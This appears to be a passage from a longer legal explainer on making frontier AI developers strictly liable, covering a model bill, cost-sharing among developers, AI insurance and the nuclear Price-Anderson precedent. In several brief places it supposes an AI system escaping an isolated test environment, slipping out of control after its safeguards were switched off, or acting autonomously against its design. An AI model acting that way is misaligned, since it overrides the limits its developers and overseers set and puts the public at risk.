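Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and handling nuclear waste, requires no proof of a defect. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a republished article by law professor Deven Desai, argues that lawyers could use this rule against a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in an isolated test environment.

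Most American courts apply a version of this rule with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving is dangerous, but it doesn't qualify because it is in common use.

Porcaro argues that frontier AI meets the first condition, because its safeguards will always be imperfect. He accepts that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, which would exclude most data theft. The second condition is also open to dispute. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the models behind them. Having so few developers may not be enough to meet the condition, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats power lines as in common use even though few companies operate them.

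Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. His prediction is convincing for ordinary chatbots, but a court might be more willing to impose strict liability on a company that switched off a model's safeguards to test its hacking skills and then lost control of it.

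### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Legislators could settle the question by statute. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want developers and users to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a draft bill for state legislatures in July 2026, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026).

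Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would apply only if a model caused one of these results:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

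The bill covers general-purpose models capable of such harm whose developers have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run. It does not cover the scan reader, which performs a single task.

A developer could not escape liability by proving that it was careful, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Victims could demand full compensation from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost. Contracts that make customers reimburse the developer would be void. Deployers, universities and firms that build on someone else's model would be exempt from the new liability, but ordinary negligence and product liability law would still apply to them.

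Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill does not define how much help to an attacker counts as causing it. The numerical threshold also produces odd results, because it applies to the total deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months. Suppose a chatbot causes 3 deaths a year per 10 million users. With 400 million users, it causes 120 deaths, and every family can claim without proving a defect. With 300 million users, it causes 90, and none of the families can use the new rule.

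The bill does not require developers to have insurance or a minimum amount of assets. A developer with €2 billion in assets that owed its victims €50 billion under the bill would therefore pay at most €2 billion.

### Objections to strict liability

Kahn warns that strict liability could restrict open-source AI. Under the model bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, even though it could not recall those copies. Suppose a free model brings the public €20 million of benefits a year, causes €5 million of expected harm and earns its developer €1 million. Publishing it would benefit society, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose €4 million a year and so would keep the model private.

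Supporters can answer that irreversible releases deserve special caution, and that victims will bear the losses if the developer does not pay for them. The bill also excludes models that are incapable of catastrophic harm, but a developer may not know before release whether its model is one of them.

Small firms are mostly exempt, but their suppliers might raise prices to cover the risk. Kahn also warns that AI companies could move into their customers' businesses. A developer that pays for what goes wrong in its customers' products has a reason to sell those products itself, so the firm with the ranking program could find itself competing with its own supplier.

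Another objection is that making a company pay for harm nobody could have foreseen is pointless as well as unfair, because the company could not have guarded against it. But strict liability gives developers a reason to search for unknown dangers and to release models more slowly. Compensation also matters to victims whether or not anyone foresaw the harm.

Developers may also object to the **overlap with regulation**, since they would pay for the precautions that the law requires and then for any damage that still occurs. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, rejects the argument, made by some opponents of regulation, that liability makes safety rules unnecessary. Shavell's conditions support Marcus on catastrophes, because safety rules are needed most when a developer cannot pay for the damage. Liability still gives developers that can pay a reason to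 act on risks that the rules missed.

### Sharing the cost among developers

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which guarantee funds pay the customers of a failed insurer.

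In the €50 billion example, the developer would pay its €2 billion and the other developers would pay the remaining €48 billion. A developer with a 25% share of that remainder would owe €12 billion for a disaster it did not cause. Friedman argues that this would lead developers to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share safety technology. He suggests an exemption from competition law to make such agreements possible.

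The obvious worry is that a company will take more risks when others bear the cost (moral hazard). Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. That developer's expected liability would still be €200,000, as it is now, so its behaviour would improve only if its competitors had the power to inspect it and punish carelessness. Developers guard their secrets closely, so the law would probably have to give competitors or an independent body that power.

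A mutual insurer, which its customers own, could be such a body. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

### What insurers offer in 2026

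Insurers are reducing their cover for AI. In 2026 more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from future policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that it had used AI. Not all insurers that receive permission exclude AI, however, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its permission.

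CSIS reproduces a comparison of how eight main types of business insurance treat 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, 9 had limited cover and 13 had full cover. Product liability policies could still cover injuries caused by defective AI, and employment policies could still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools. The developer of the scan reader and the employer using the ranking program may therefore still find cover.

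Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap in AI coverage. Munich Re pays out when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, about 100 companies claim each year, and the total will almost never exceed €140 million. If all the companies use one model and fail together, claims still average €100 million a year, but the insurer owes €10 billion all at once, on average once a century.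 Insurers also cannot easily check how a customer uses AI, so they struggle to charge careless customers more.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of limited assets if insurers could judge the risk. If the developer with €2 billion had to insure the full €50 billion, a fair premium would be at least €5 million a year. The €1 million safeguard would cut that premium by €2.5 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But no insurer offers that much cover, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Requiring only €300 million would change little, because the developer could already pay that much.

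Insurers may also fail to make their customers safer. A 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By paying ransoms, insurers may also have financed more attacks. Better data could help insurers set prices. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the US government have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

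The nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability. Private insurers would not fully cover American reactors in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or almost $16 billion across about 95 reactors. In a serious accident, operators lose most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Operators owe nothing beyond the combined limit, and Congress decides what further help to give.

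No accident has yet required the shared contributions, so the system's largest layer is untested. Japanese law, by contrast, made the operator of the Fukushima plant liable without limit but required only ¥120 billion of financial security. After the 2011 disaster, compensation exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the state had to finance the operator and take control of it.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, has called for compulsory AI insurance like that for nuclear reactors. CSIS objects that reactors stand in known places under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use each AI model. The objection is weaker if only frontier developers must insure, since they are even easier to identify than reactors. But there are so few of them that each would have to pledge much more. To raise the same $16 billion, five developers would have to pledge $3.2 billion each, compared with $166 million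 per reactor.

A cap also limits the incentive to be careful. If the developer's liability in the €50 billion example were capped at €16 billion, its expected liability would be €1.6 million a year. The safeguard that costs €1 million would save it only €800,000, so an authority would still have to require the safeguard, as nuclear regulators do when they license a plant.
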